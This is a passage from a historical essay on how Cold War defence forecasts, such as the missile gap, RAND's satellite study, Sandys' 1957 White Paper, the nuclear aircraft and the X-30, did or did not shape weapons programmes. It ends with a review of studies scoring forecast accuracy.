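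Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts simply replaced "bombers" with "missiles" in their forecast and kept the number 500. The Soviet Union did have rockets, but nobody had evidence that it was producing them on that scale. Sputnik let the analysts keep their view of Soviet aims while admitting that the bombers had not appeared. The CIA's analysts, who had been right about the bombers, accepted the new figure too.

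The table gives forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers, followed by the number that later analysis found. It draws on a declassified essay by two CIA analysts in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Middle of | Majority, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Majority, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
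| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The majority's main mistake in February 1960 was to assume that because the Soviet Union kept testing the R-7, it would deploy the missile widely. Sakharov's overestimate of the warhead's weight contributed to this mistake by making the R-7 oversized. The missile needed a huge launch site and fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for better ones.

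In 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had conducted 25 test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 they had expected, and concluded that the missile programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort. The intelligence agencies also began to estimate what the Soviet Union was likely to build, instead of what it could build. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense cited this change to explain why there was no missile gap. Lyndon Johnson, who was leading the Senate's inquiry, demanded to know why the yardstick had changed and by how much. The new method was better, although a change that lowers a frightening estimate in an election year looks suspicious.

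The analysts then had to prove that a missile programme on the forecast scale did not exist. They examined about 95 possible launch locations and confirmed only the test range. A CIA official calculated that such a programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen them. The Air Force answered that the U-2 had not covered most of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two real missile sites, and the flights ended.

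In August 1960 a US Corona spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing about his missiles. On 21 September US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet long-range missile force had 10 to 25 launchers, and they expected no marked increase in the following months.

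Even that was too high, by the later count. All the services had overestimated, but the Army and Navy were much closer than the Air Force. The Army and Navy stood to lose money if the Soviet missile force looked large, so their accuracy is weak evidence of better analysis. Thomas Lanphier, an Air Force ally who told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, also had an interest in the estimates because he worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile.

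### What the United States bought

Eisenhower had received another warning five days before the estimate of 500 missiles. On 7 November 1957, a committee first led by H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND, warned him that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. It recommended raising the planned force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and the number of Polaris submarines from 6 to 18, and spending about $25 billion on shelters against radioactive fallout. The findings leaked to the press within weeks.

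Eisenhower disliked the report and never built the shelters, but his plans for missiles grew almost every year. By his last budget, in January 1961, they included 19 submarines, about 540 Minutemen (a smaller solid-fuel missile) and some 250 Atlases and Titans. His plans had roughly reached the committee's numbers in just over three years. This doesn't show that he was following its advice, since he was also under pressure from Congress and the services, and from the reaction to Sputnik, to build more missiles.

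John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no such gap, and the White House played down the remark. In March Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines. In 1964 McNamara settled the final force at 1,000 Minutemen, 54 Titans and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles.

In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States had insured itself against a Soviet build-up that was possible but had not happened, and that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. This is the most direct testimony that a forecast of Soviet missiles produced American ones, but it doesn't fit the dates very well. Most of the additional Minutemen, and about half the additional submarines, were in budgets that Kennedy sent to Congress after the September 1961 estimate. By then McNamara knew how small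 the Soviet force was, though he could still fear what the Soviet Union would build later in the decade.

He was also bargaining with the Air Force, which wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and with a Congress that had heard Kennedy promise to close the gap. Correcting the forecast did not release politicians from the promises it had persuaded them to make. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy later asked officials to find out where the story had come from, and remarked that Eisenhower's administration had helped spread it.

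### Did the Soviet Union follow?

The Soviet Union had only 91 intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1963, but by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The evidence that it was reacting to the American buildup is mostly timing. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which many historians explain partly by the American lead. In 1963, when the United States was already deploying Minuteman, his government approved the UR-100, a small missile that could be mass-produced. If the forecast of a missile gap increased the American force, it may also have increased the Soviet one several years later, after the period it covered had ended.

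But the Soviet leaders would have built many missiles anyway. The R-7's two successors were already in development in 1960, before Kennedy took office, and Penkovsky told his handlers in 1961 that a large force would eventually come. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became Secretary of Defense, thought that Soviet planning owed more to history and bureaucracy than to American moves. According to a summary by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he argued that an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex" had made Americans hurry to close imaginary gaps, while Soviet planners followed a tradition of land war in Europe and Asia. In an American estimate from the 1960s, published by the Office of the Historian, Soviet long-range forces were likewise much stronger against Europe and Asia than against North America.

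A simple theory of action and reaction does not easily explain the late 1960s. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union continued until it had about 50 percent more than the United States. The American build-up may still have set off a Soviet one that American restraint could not stop, because reactions can be slow and a government that has built new factories has reasons to keep them busy.

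### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND by warning that a Soviet attack could destroy American bombers at their bases, rejected the idea that exaggeration drove the arms race. He made his case in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 and extended it in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). He collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that secretaries of defense had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. Each forecast gave a range. The midpoint was too high in only two of them, and the top of the range reached the true number in only nine.

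The forecasts of missile silos also got worse. On average the midpoint fell short by about 80 silos for each year of the forecast period, and the shortfall grew by nearly 13 a year. Wohlstetter found that the typical forecast predicted about a third of the silos that the Soviet Union had not yet begun when the forecast was made. He suspected that analysts were overcorrecting for the missile gap, which McNamara had cited in 1964 as a warning against high estimates. He noted that even during the gap, analysts had badly underestimated the shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, and that by 1963 this error roughly cancelled out their overestimate of long-range missiles.

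The critic Michael Nacht replied that the forecasts had improved, because the predicted totals came closer to the actual totals. Wohlstetter answered with the example of a rival that builds 100 missiles every year and a forecaster who always predicts 10 more. In the tenth year, the forecaster adds 10 to the 900 already built and predicts a total of 910 against an actual 1,000. That total is 91% right, although the forecaster predicts new missiles no better than in the first year. Wohlstetter's reply seems sound. Two other critics, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, said that nobody believed overestimation was invariable, and Wohlstetter quoted Stone's own claim that the Pentagon "invariably exaggerates".

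His figures have weaknesses that this exchange did not address. The 51 forecasts are not independent, because they repeatedly cover the same few Soviet programmes, and one underestimated build-up could account for most of the misses. They also start in 1962, just after belief in the missile gap collapsed, and they count launchers, which is only one measure of a force. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) summarises an article by Pavel Podvig, who found that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet missiles could do. The United States could therefore exaggerate the threat even when it undercounted the missiles.

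Wohlstetter also showed that American spending on strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in the 1952 budget to $7.7 billion in the 1976 budget, in constant dollars, so the United States was not racing in any ordinary sense. But much of the saving came from retiring about 1,500 medium bombers and most of the air defences, while the country went from no intercontinental missiles to more than a thousand.

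Wohlstetter's count disproves the claim that American officials always exaggerated, but it doesn't show that American building left the Soviet force unchanged. If Moscow was reacting to Minuteman and Polaris by building more, and American analysts didn't allow for that, their forecasts would have been too low, which is the error Wohlstetter found.

### What the forecasts moved

The bomber gap and missile gap forecasts had little effect on which weapons the United States developed. Boeing was already delivering B-52s in 1955, the Navy started Polaris in 1956, and Air Force engineers were studying what became Minuteman before Sputnik. The forecasts could only affect how many of these weapons the country bought and how soon.

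The link between forecasts and decisions is unusually clear for the B-52 schedule. Officials raised the planned production rate when reports of Soviet bombers became more alarming and lowered it when they became less so, and Wilson gave the faulty intelligence as a reason for the cut. The evidence for missiles is less clear. It consists of McNamara's testimony, whose dates fit that link poorly, and the Gaither committee's targets, which the government met without ever adopting the report.

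The question of whether unfunded predictions fared worse has an odd answer here because the relevant funding was Soviet. Moscow did not fund the 700 heavy bombers that Americans expected, and they were never built. It did fund hundreds of medium-range missiles that American analysts had not expected. If American forecasts had steered Soviet production in the 1950s, the Soviet Union should have built more heavy bombers and fewer medium-range missiles.

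The Kennedy administration after September 1961 came closest to ignoring the forecast. Eisenhower had planned for about 1,100 American missiles when official estimates predicted hundreds of Soviet ones. Kennedy and McNamara knew that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers, yet they approved a force of about 1,700. Some of the increase must have come from promises made while the gap was still believable. But the larger forecast went with the smaller force, which suggests that the services' demands and domestic politics would have produced a big missile programme even without a predicted gap, though perhaps a somewhat smaller one.

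## Forecasts that were ignored, that stopped programmes, or that money could not make true

About a decade before American analysts misjudged the Soviet missile force, RAND engineers gave the Army Air Forces a far more accurate forecast, but the service did almost nothing with it.

### RAND's satellite

The forecast came out of a rivalry between the Navy and the Army Air Forces. In March 1946 Harvey Hall, whose Navy team had been studying satellites, proposed a joint project. Curtis LeMay, then the Air Forces' head of research, turned it down because the air generals saw satellites as an extension of strategic bombing and therefore as their responsibility. LeMay needed expertise to match the Navy's, so he went to RAND, then a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to *Beyond Horizons* (Spires, 1998), a history of the Air Force in space, a team of sixteen wrote a 250-page engineering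 study in three weeks.

RAND's engineers concluded that the United States could put a 500-pound satellite into orbit 300 miles up within five years, for $150 million. The physicist Louis Ridenour wrote that a satellite could watch the weather, check bomb damage, and relay messages from a height at which it would circle the Earth once a day. In the report's introduction, David Griggs predicted that the first satellite would "inflame the imagination of mankind" and might affect the world as much as the atomic bomb had.

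Griggs came close to describing the reaction to Sputnik eleven years early. An American weather satellite flew in 1960 and a communications satellite in a 24-hour orbit in 1963. Nobody launched a satellite in 1951, the date RAND gave, but that date assumed $150 million that nobody spent, so the miss is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. Five years was probably too optimistic even with the money. Spires describes the design as a three-stage rocket burning liquid hydrogen, and no American hydrogen-fuelled stage reached orbit until 1963. The rocket that launched Sputnik burned kerosene, which is much easier to handle.

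Officials read the study but did not commit to building a satellite. In May 1946 a joint Army and Navy board discussed the satellite and decided that its military value did not justify the cost. In February 1947 RAND submitted a detailed design for an $82 million reconnaissance satellite. The Air Force's equipment command replied in December that it was feasible but expensive, and that its use was unclear. In January 1948 General Hoyt Vandenberg, soon to be chief of staff, claimed "logical responsibility" for satellites on the Air Force's behalf but did not offer to build one. In March a Pentagon committee found that neither service had shown a use that justified the cost.

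By 1954 the Eisenhower administration badly wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union had, and the Air Force was about to pay for Atlas, which could also launch a satellite. In March RAND proposed a satellite that would send back television pictures, at a cost of $165 million to $330 million over seven years. The generals took up the proposal, although it would cost more than the satellite they had refused. The Air Force issued a requirement that November, and the following year it set 1965 as the operational date. It also gave three companies design contracts worth $500,000 each.

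Spires credits RAND's series of studies with keeping the idea of a satellite alive and supplying the technical case for it. But nobody can point to any time that the 1946 forecast itself saved. The Soviet Union, which had not commissioned the forecast, launched the first satellite. The first American satellites to photograph the Soviet Union successfully dropped their film in capsules instead of transmitting television pictures.

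### Two studies that arrived at the wrong time

In 1957 von Kármán agreed to direct a sequel to *Toward New Horizons*. The National Academy of Sciences ran the study over two summers at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. More than 300 people took part, and the Air Force paid $825,000.

During the first summer, some of the scientists wanted to discuss military satellites. Officers discouraged this because they feared that Congress would see satellites as another Air Force extravagance. One participant recalled that the idea was "ridiculed by most and ruled off the agenda". Sputnik went up on 4 October, as the scientists were finishing their report, and the Air Force scrapped the report and asked for a new one.

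Now the officers wanted space above all, but von Kármán insisted on a balanced study of air power. He warned that high-level support for space had swung from indifference to all-out enthusiasm and crash programmes. The second report, in December 1958, discussed satellites at length but also covered bombers, transports, materials and limited war. Many senior generals came from the bomber force, and they disliked both the chapters on limited war and the space chapters, which seemed to threaten their mission. General Thomas Power, who had commissioned the study, had left for the bomber command before the first summer was over. Gorn calls the study's influence "nil" in one place and "minimal" in another.

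Gorn writes that the Air Force soon all but forgot New Horizons II. General David Jones, the chief of staff, ordered the study in August 1974, and it covered the years 1985 to 2000. All but one of the study group's 49 members were in uniform, and they wrote it alongside their ordinary jobs in the Pentagon. Scientists and the command that developed weapons served only as consultants, so the people who would have had to carry out the recommendations had little stake in them. The study reached Jones in May 1975, when Congress was unwilling to pay for new weapons after Vietnam.

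The table compares some of the predictions in both studies with later events.

| Study | Prediction or proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Woods Hole, 1958 | Missiles in hardened, widely spread silos | Minuteman, from 1962 |
| Woods Hole | Minuteman with decoys and clustered warheads | Minuteman III, with three warheads, from 1970 |
| Woods Hole | Satellites to warn of missile attack | In regular use from the early 1970s |
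| Woods Hole | Dyna-Soar, a crewed glider launched by rocket | Cancelled in 1963 |
| Woods Hole | Nuclear rockets for heavy loads | Ground tests in the 1960s, no flights |
| New Horizons II, 1975 | Attack at night and in bad weather | Widespread by the 1991 Gulf War |
| New Horizons II | Precise positions from satellites in any weather | Global Positioning System, fully operational in 1995 |
| New Horizons II | Transport able to fly anywhere and back without refuelling | Never built |
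| New Horizons II | Laser weapons, first on aircraft and then in space | An airborne laser destroyed a missile in a 2010 test; the programme then ended |

These items were selected, so they can't give a success rate, but they do show that a study with almost no influence can still contain good predictions. Most of the successes were programmes already under way when the forecasters wrote. The Air Force was already developing Minuteman in 1958, and the Pentagon had approved the Global Positioning System in December 1973. Officers had briefed the Woods Hole scientists on the main weapons in development before their study began. Most of the failures in the table needed a large new commitment, and nobody made one that lasted.

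Woods Hole may have had more influence than Gorn concluded. Its scientists recommended composite materials, large transport aircraft and vertical take-off in 1958, and Project Forecast recommended all three five years later. Guyford Stever, the executive director of Woods Hole, chaired the Scientific Advisory Board when Schriever's panels met. But the three ideas were common among aeronautical engineers, and no one seems to have traced a decision to Woods Hole.

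### Vannevar Bush and the impossible rocket

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket could not carry an atomic bomb accurately enough to hit a city, and would not be able to for many years. He wished the American public would "leave that out of their thinking". When a senator asked whom he had in mind, he named General Arnold, who had recommended such weapons to the Secretary of War the month before.

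Bush could act on his views because he chaired the Pentagon's main research boards until October 1948. Spires describes him as sparing with money for projects that could not guarantee progress. A pessimistic forecast could also fulfil itself. Spires describes a circular argument that held back missiles in those years, in which officials refused to fund work on the technical problems because the missile looked impossible, and it kept looking impossible because nobody had solved them.

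It is harder to show that Bush's forecast stopped any particular programme. The Air Forces cancelled the long-range rocket MX-774 because President Truman's economy drive had cut their funds, and they had already dropped eleven other missile projects in December 1946. Their rule was to protect the weapons that could be ready soonest, which put a rocket that might take ten years at a disadvantage whoever was advising them. Von Kármán, Bush's opponent in this argument, also thought a successful ballistic missile was at least a decade away.

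Bush was not far wrong about the timing either. The first intercontinental rocket flew twelve years after he spoke, and his judgement made sense for a bomb weighing about five tons, before anyone knew how to make a light hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government had no reason to defer to Bush, yet it committed to its missile no sooner than the Americans did. His pessimism may have prevented some early American work on engines and guidance, but it probably did not delay the American missile by many years.

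### The end of the manned fighter, 1957

Britain's Defence White Paper of April 1957 is a clearer case, because it contained both the forecast and the decision. Duncan Sandys, the new Minister of Defence, had led the wartime committee that investigated Germany's rockets and flying bombs. He concluded that guided missiles would in time replace the fighters defending Britain. He thought the Royal Air Force (RAF) was unlikely to need a fighter more advanced than the English Electric P.1, then in development, so work on later designs would stop. He also gave up the supersonic bomber, because he expected it to take about ten years to arrive and ballistic missiles were coming.

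| Project | Purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Avro 730 | Supersonic reconnaissance aircraft and bomber | Cancelled |
| Designs to requirement F.155 | Large supersonic fighter carrying missiles | Cancelled |
| Saunders-Roe SR.177 | Fighter with both a jet and a rocket engine | Cancelled for the RAF; all work ended within about a year |
| English Electric P.1 | Supersonic fighter | Kept; in service as the Lightning from 1960 to 1988 |
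| Vulcan and Victor | Bombers | Kept; the last Victors flew as tankers until 1993 |
| Bloodhound | Anti-aircraft missile | Kept; in service from 1958 to 1991 |
| Blue Streak | Ballistic missile | Kept, then cancelled as a weapon in 1960 |

The Lightning, which Sandys treated as the RAF's last crewed fighter, served for 28 years. The missile meant to replace bombers never entered service, and Vulcans and Victors remained Britain's main nuclear force until submarines with Polaris missiles took over in 1969. By then the RAF was receiving the American Phantom, a fighter that first flew about a year after the White Paper. A fighter version of the Tornado followed in the 1980s and the Typhoon in the 2000s. In the Falklands War of 1982, Royal Navy Sea Harriers shot down about twenty Argentine aircraft. The RAF still defends British airspace with crewed fighters, almost seventy years after the White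 Paper.

Sandys had some good arguments. Fighters could not intercept ballistic missiles, and even if the RAF shot down most of the bombers, a few hydrogen bombs would have destroyed the country. But Soviet bombers did not disappear, someone had to identify unknown aircraft before anyone fired at them, and Britain went on fighting distant wars in which its fixed missile batteries were no use.

The forecast may not have caused all of these cancellations. The government wanted to cut defence spending and end conscription, so the Treasury might have cancelled one or two of the aircraft without any theory about missiles. The United States cancelled an advanced fighter, the F-108, in 1959 without following Sandys. But it kept building other fighters, as did France, whose Mirage III entered service in 1961 and sold well abroad. The forecast fulfilled itself in the sense that Sandys could keep Britain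 from having a new fighter of its own for a long time. But missiles still could not do everything a fighter did, so Britain bought fighters from the United States.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American nuclear aircraft programme had money and official forecasts that it would work. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium releases roughly two million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of jet fuel, so a bomber with a reactor could in principle stay up for days. The Army Air Forces began paying for studies in 1946. In 1948 Project Lexington, a group of scientists meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Atomic Energy Commission that nuclear flight was probably feasible but would take about fifteen years and more than a billion dollars.

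One obstacle was shielding. Stopping a reactor's neutrons and gamma rays takes thick layers of material, some of it very dense. The thickness needed does not shrink much with the size of the reactor, so a reactor small enough to fly needs an enormous shield for its power. Engineers tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force tested the idea by flying a converted B-36 bomber with a small working reactor on board. The crew sat in a lead-lined compartment weighing about twelve tons, and ordinary engines provided all the thrust.

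The other obstacle was getting the heat into the air. In a normal jet engine the fuel burns in the air itself, so the gas can be hotter than the metal around it. In a nuclear engine the heat has to pass from solid fuel to the air, so the fuel must always be hotter than the air. The temperature the reactor's materials can survive therefore limits the thrust. The reactor also needs a large surface for the air to flow over, which makes it bulkier, and a bulkier reactor needs a heavier shield.

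General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat alone in Idaho in 1956, but the equipment was far too large for an aircraft. Gorn records that in 1958 the Woods Hole committee on propulsion still listed shielding and heat transfer as unsolved, while praising nuclear propulsion's promise for very long flights. That December, *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, but it helped the programme's supporters in Congress.

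President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. He told Congress that after about fifteen years and a billion dollars, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. The programme had used roughly the time and money that Project Lexington estimated, without producing an aircraft.

The Eisenhower administration cut the programme back in 1953 and the Air Force kept changing what it wanted, but unsteady support may not be the only reason it failed. The Soviet Union also flew a reactor in a bomber in the 1960s and never built an aircraft that ran on one. The need had also faded, because by 1961 tankers could refuel a B-52 in the air and missiles could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour with no crew to protect.

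### Forecast II and the X-30

The Air Force funded the recommendations of its 1986 forecast more deliberately than those of any other. General Lawrence Skantze, who had worked on Project Forecast as a young officer, commanded the organisation that developed the Air Force's weapons. He had about 175 Air Force employees review some 2,000 ideas. They chose 39 technologies and 31 systems, including spacecraft driven by antiprotons, computers that used light, and helmets that showed pilots all the information they needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF in the Twenty-first Century* (1986) reports that Skantze planned to give these projects a tenth of the science and technology budget every year until 1993.

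After Forecast II, the service had added $147 million to its science and technology budget by late 1987. The command also asked 24 companies how much of their own $2 billion in research for the Air Force supported Forecast II projects. They reported nearly $870 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Some of this was probably old work under a new name, because companies had good reason to tell a customer that they shared its priorities. When the Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the list, its chairman, Robert Lucky, told Skantze that reviewers often saw "old programs into which program managers were trying to breathe new life". Some reviewers also thought Forecast II had started from what the Air Force expected to need and gathered technologies to fit. Much of it was therefore a normative forecast that read like an exploratory one.

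Its best-known project was the National Aerospace Plane, whose test aircraft, the X-30, was to take off from a runway and fly into orbit in a single stage. Skantze said Forecast II had confirmed that the technology was "now within our reach". In February 1986 President Reagan told Congress that such a craft might fly from Washington to Tokyo in two hours by the end of the 1990s. The forecast did not start the project, as development work dated from 1985. NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for long-shot research, had been involved from the beginning.

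The appeal of the idea comes from the weight of oxygen. A rocket needs a total change in speed of about 9.3 kilometres per second to reach orbit, once gravity and air resistance have taken their share. If its exhaust leaves at 4.4 kilometres per second, as in a good hydrogen engine, then

take-off weight ÷ weight on reaching orbit = e^(9.3/4.4) ≈ 8.3.

Propellant must then make up nearly 88% of the vehicle's weight, and about six-sevenths of that propellant is oxygen. An aircraft whose engines took oxygen from the air could avoid carrying most of that weight. But it would have to stay in the atmosphere while it accelerated to many times the speed of sound, which would heat its skin severely. Its engines would also have to burn fuel in air that passed through them in about a thousandth of a second. Wind tunnels could not properly reproduce flight above about Mach 8, so the designers relied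 on supercomputers for higher speeds.

In 1988 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the original schedule in *National Aero-Space Plane*. The government would decide in 1990 whether to build the X-30 and would start flying it in 1994, and a prototype of a working vehicle was possible by the late 1990s. The auditors called the programme high-risk but did not oppose it. *The National Aero-Space Plane* (1988), an article in GAO's journal, estimated that the programme could cost more than $3.3 billion by 1994 and argued that foreign competition made it too important to give up.

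In December 1992 the auditors reported that the estimated cost had risen from $3.1 billion to $17 billion, that key technologies were in trouble and that the date of the first flight was uncertain. GAO's follow-up report, *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993), said the government then put off the decision to build. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had already complained that the project seemed no closer to orbit than six years before. *Lawmaker Acts to Retool Space Plane Project*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported his plan for a craft of 50,000 pounds instead of 350,000, at a cost of $5 billion. Congress did not rescue the X-30, and the programme soon ended without building it.

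The X-30's fate shows that the planned budget was too small, but not what a much larger one would have achieved, because the government never spent anything like $17 billion. In 2004 NASA flew a small unmanned aircraft with the same type of engine. A rocket carried it up to speed, and it then flew under its own power for about ten seconds, reaching nearly ten times the speed of sound. Forecast II's other projects had mixed results. American fighter pilots received helmet displays in the early 2000s, although the target for the full system was the mid-1990s, and nobody has built an antiproton engine.

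### When a forecast moved hardware

The forecasts that changed what the United States built had a sponsor who controlled money and wanted to see the machine made. LeMay controlled research money in 1946, but he wanted RAND's study mainly to keep the Navy from taking over satellites, and once the Navy's proposal was dead, the study had served its purpose. Schriever wanted the transport that became the C-5A, and he could start work on it himself.

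The forecast also had to address a question that funders were already asking. RAND's satellite proposal did so in 1954 but not in 1946, although the idea had changed little. Such timing is partly luck. The Woods Hole scientists lost their audience twice, first because officers refused to consider satellites and later because they were interested in little else.

Finally, the machine had to be possible with the materials and knowledge that the money could produce in time, which is easier to judge in hindsight. In 1948 serious scientists thought a nuclear aircraft was feasible, while Bush thought long-range missiles would remain a fantasy for years. Anyone judging in advance whether a forecast will steer events therefore has better evidence about its sponsor and timing than about whether the machine will work.

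A forecast can stop a programme even if it is wrong, as long as its sponsor has the authority to cancel the work and a reason to save money. The supersonic fighters that Sandys cancelled were physically possible, and his forecast of what would replace them was largely wrong, but the projects ended as soon as he acted on it.

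## What accuracy studies can and cannot show

Historians remember the forecasts in the earlier sections partly because something dramatic followed them. To be less selective, several researchers have taken a whole list of defence forecasts, waited, and counted how many came true. As the engine example showed, a good score alone can't show whether forecasters foresaw what would be built or steered it. But if scores differ between areas that defence money controlled and areas that it didn't, the difference is some evidence about steering.

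### RAND's panels of 1964

The most famous list of forecasts is in RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Its 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, estimated when future events would happen in six fields, including science, space and weapons. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to gather expert opinion without a meeting that the loudest person might dominate. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds, the organisers sent back the group's median date and anonymous arguments for unusual answers, and asked everyone to reconsider.

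Successive rounds brought opinions together. The science panel's median date for the wide use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, although rewording the question may have contributed. Agreement does not make a forecast accurate, however, and a later RAND critique by Harold Sackman called the method's forecasting record suspect.

The published reviews of the 1964 forecasts don't settle how accurate the forecasts were, because none of them scores the forecasts properly. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, names thirteen forecasts that were on target, such as organ transplants and automatic translation, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. He calls this review cursory, and he was judging his own work. The science panel alone had dated 31 developments, so he left many out. He also counted a forecast as a hit if the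 thing now exists, whatever date the panel gave. Some of the hits were easy to predict. The panel expected cheap and effective fertility control, by a pill or other simple means, around 1970, but American regulators had already approved the pill in 1960.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND article, is just as anecdotal, but it cites a population forecast that anyone can check. The panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. For 2000 the panel forecast 5.1 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the early 1960s growth rate of roughly 2% a year would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel's forecast.

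The space forecasts are more useful for judging whether forecasts steer what gets built. For events less than fifteen years away, the panel's dates were unusually close together, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that the space specialists expected to keep. The specialists were in effect repeating a schedule that the government was already paying for, and Americans did land on the Moon in 1969. The panel did badly on projects that no government had committed to fund, expecting a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. The forecast did not steer the Moon landing, because President Kennedy had set that goal in 1961, and the decision to fund it led to both the confident forecast and the landing.

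### The Army's grade C

In 1988 the US Army began planning a large forecast, which it commissioned from outside experts and which became the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992). Most of it looked ten to fifteen years ahead. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, asked senior Army scientists how 104 topics had turned out. The scientists could call a forecast about right, too optimistic, too pessimistic or wrong, or say that *STAR 21* had missed something. Very few answers were "too pessimistic", and the rest divided about evenly among the other four. *STAR 21* received an overall grade of C.

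The grading was rough. In several fields one or two people graded the whole section, mostly by telephone or e-mail. Lyons, a former director of the Army Research Laboratory, was one of the two who graded computing. Most graders read a summary, so they marked some topics, such as very small drones, as missed even though the full study covered them elsewhere.

The most serious omissions were in computing and communications that civilians paid for: the World Wide Web, networked personal computers, wireless communication and search engines. The 1992 report also underestimated progress in computer memory. Daso's 1999 article *New World Vistas* points out that von Kármán's group made a similar mistake in 1945, when its report did not foresee what computers would do for the Air Force. The 1995 Air Force study that gave the article its title did anticipate the spread of the internet and handheld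 satellite navigation, but the public was already using web browsers by then.

Forecasts for hardware that mainly the Army wanted were usually too optimistic. By 2008 the Army had abandoned guns that used liquid propellant. It had also dropped a design that ignited the propellant electrically, because the igniter needed too much power for a vehicle. The electromagnetic gun, which accelerates a projectile with electric current instead of an explosive charge, was still about twenty years away. These were mostly engineering failures. The clearest failure of demand was for titanium reinforced with silicon carbide fibre. The material was excellent, but the plant that made it closed for lack of sales when the Cold War ended.

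The scientists also told Lyons and colleagues that they already knew the trends in their fields without a forecast. They valued the study because it helped them justify their plans and budgets to the Army's leaders. The study also fed into the Army's master plan for science and technology. The scientists' testimony is direct evidence of an attempt to steer development, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

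### A score of 76 per cent

The most careful accuracy study is also the most favourable to forecasters. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, papers from an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, all published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the subject best when ratings differed. The average rating was 0.76.

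That is far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 for technology forecasts of eleven years or more, which Kott and Perconti cite, but the two teams scored forecasts differently. Fye's team counted a forecast as correct only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is six years for a twenty-year forecast. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if any developed country had a fully tested, commercial or experimental system at any time up to 2020, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out statements too vague to judge, which may have raised the score, and removed the forecasters' caveats, which may have lowered it.

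Their rule does not measure how surprising each forecast was. One forecast on the list was that satellites and radar aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS prototypes had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, raises the same problem with a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and expected by 2000. About 45% came true, but nobody recorded at the time how likely informed people thought each one was, so it is hard to tell whether 45% is good. It is poor by Kahn and Wiener's own standard, though, since they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates.

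Kott and Perconti also tried a more generous measure, which counted a forecast as correct if the field had advanced significantly and was still attracting research money. By this measure, 72 of the 81 statements (89%) were correct. The measure is circular because a forecast that persuaded people to spend money in vain could score well for as long as they kept spending. The nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, would have counted as a success in 1957. Their main figure of 0.76 does not depend on this measure. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, and they concluded that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending.

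### From finished weapons back to research

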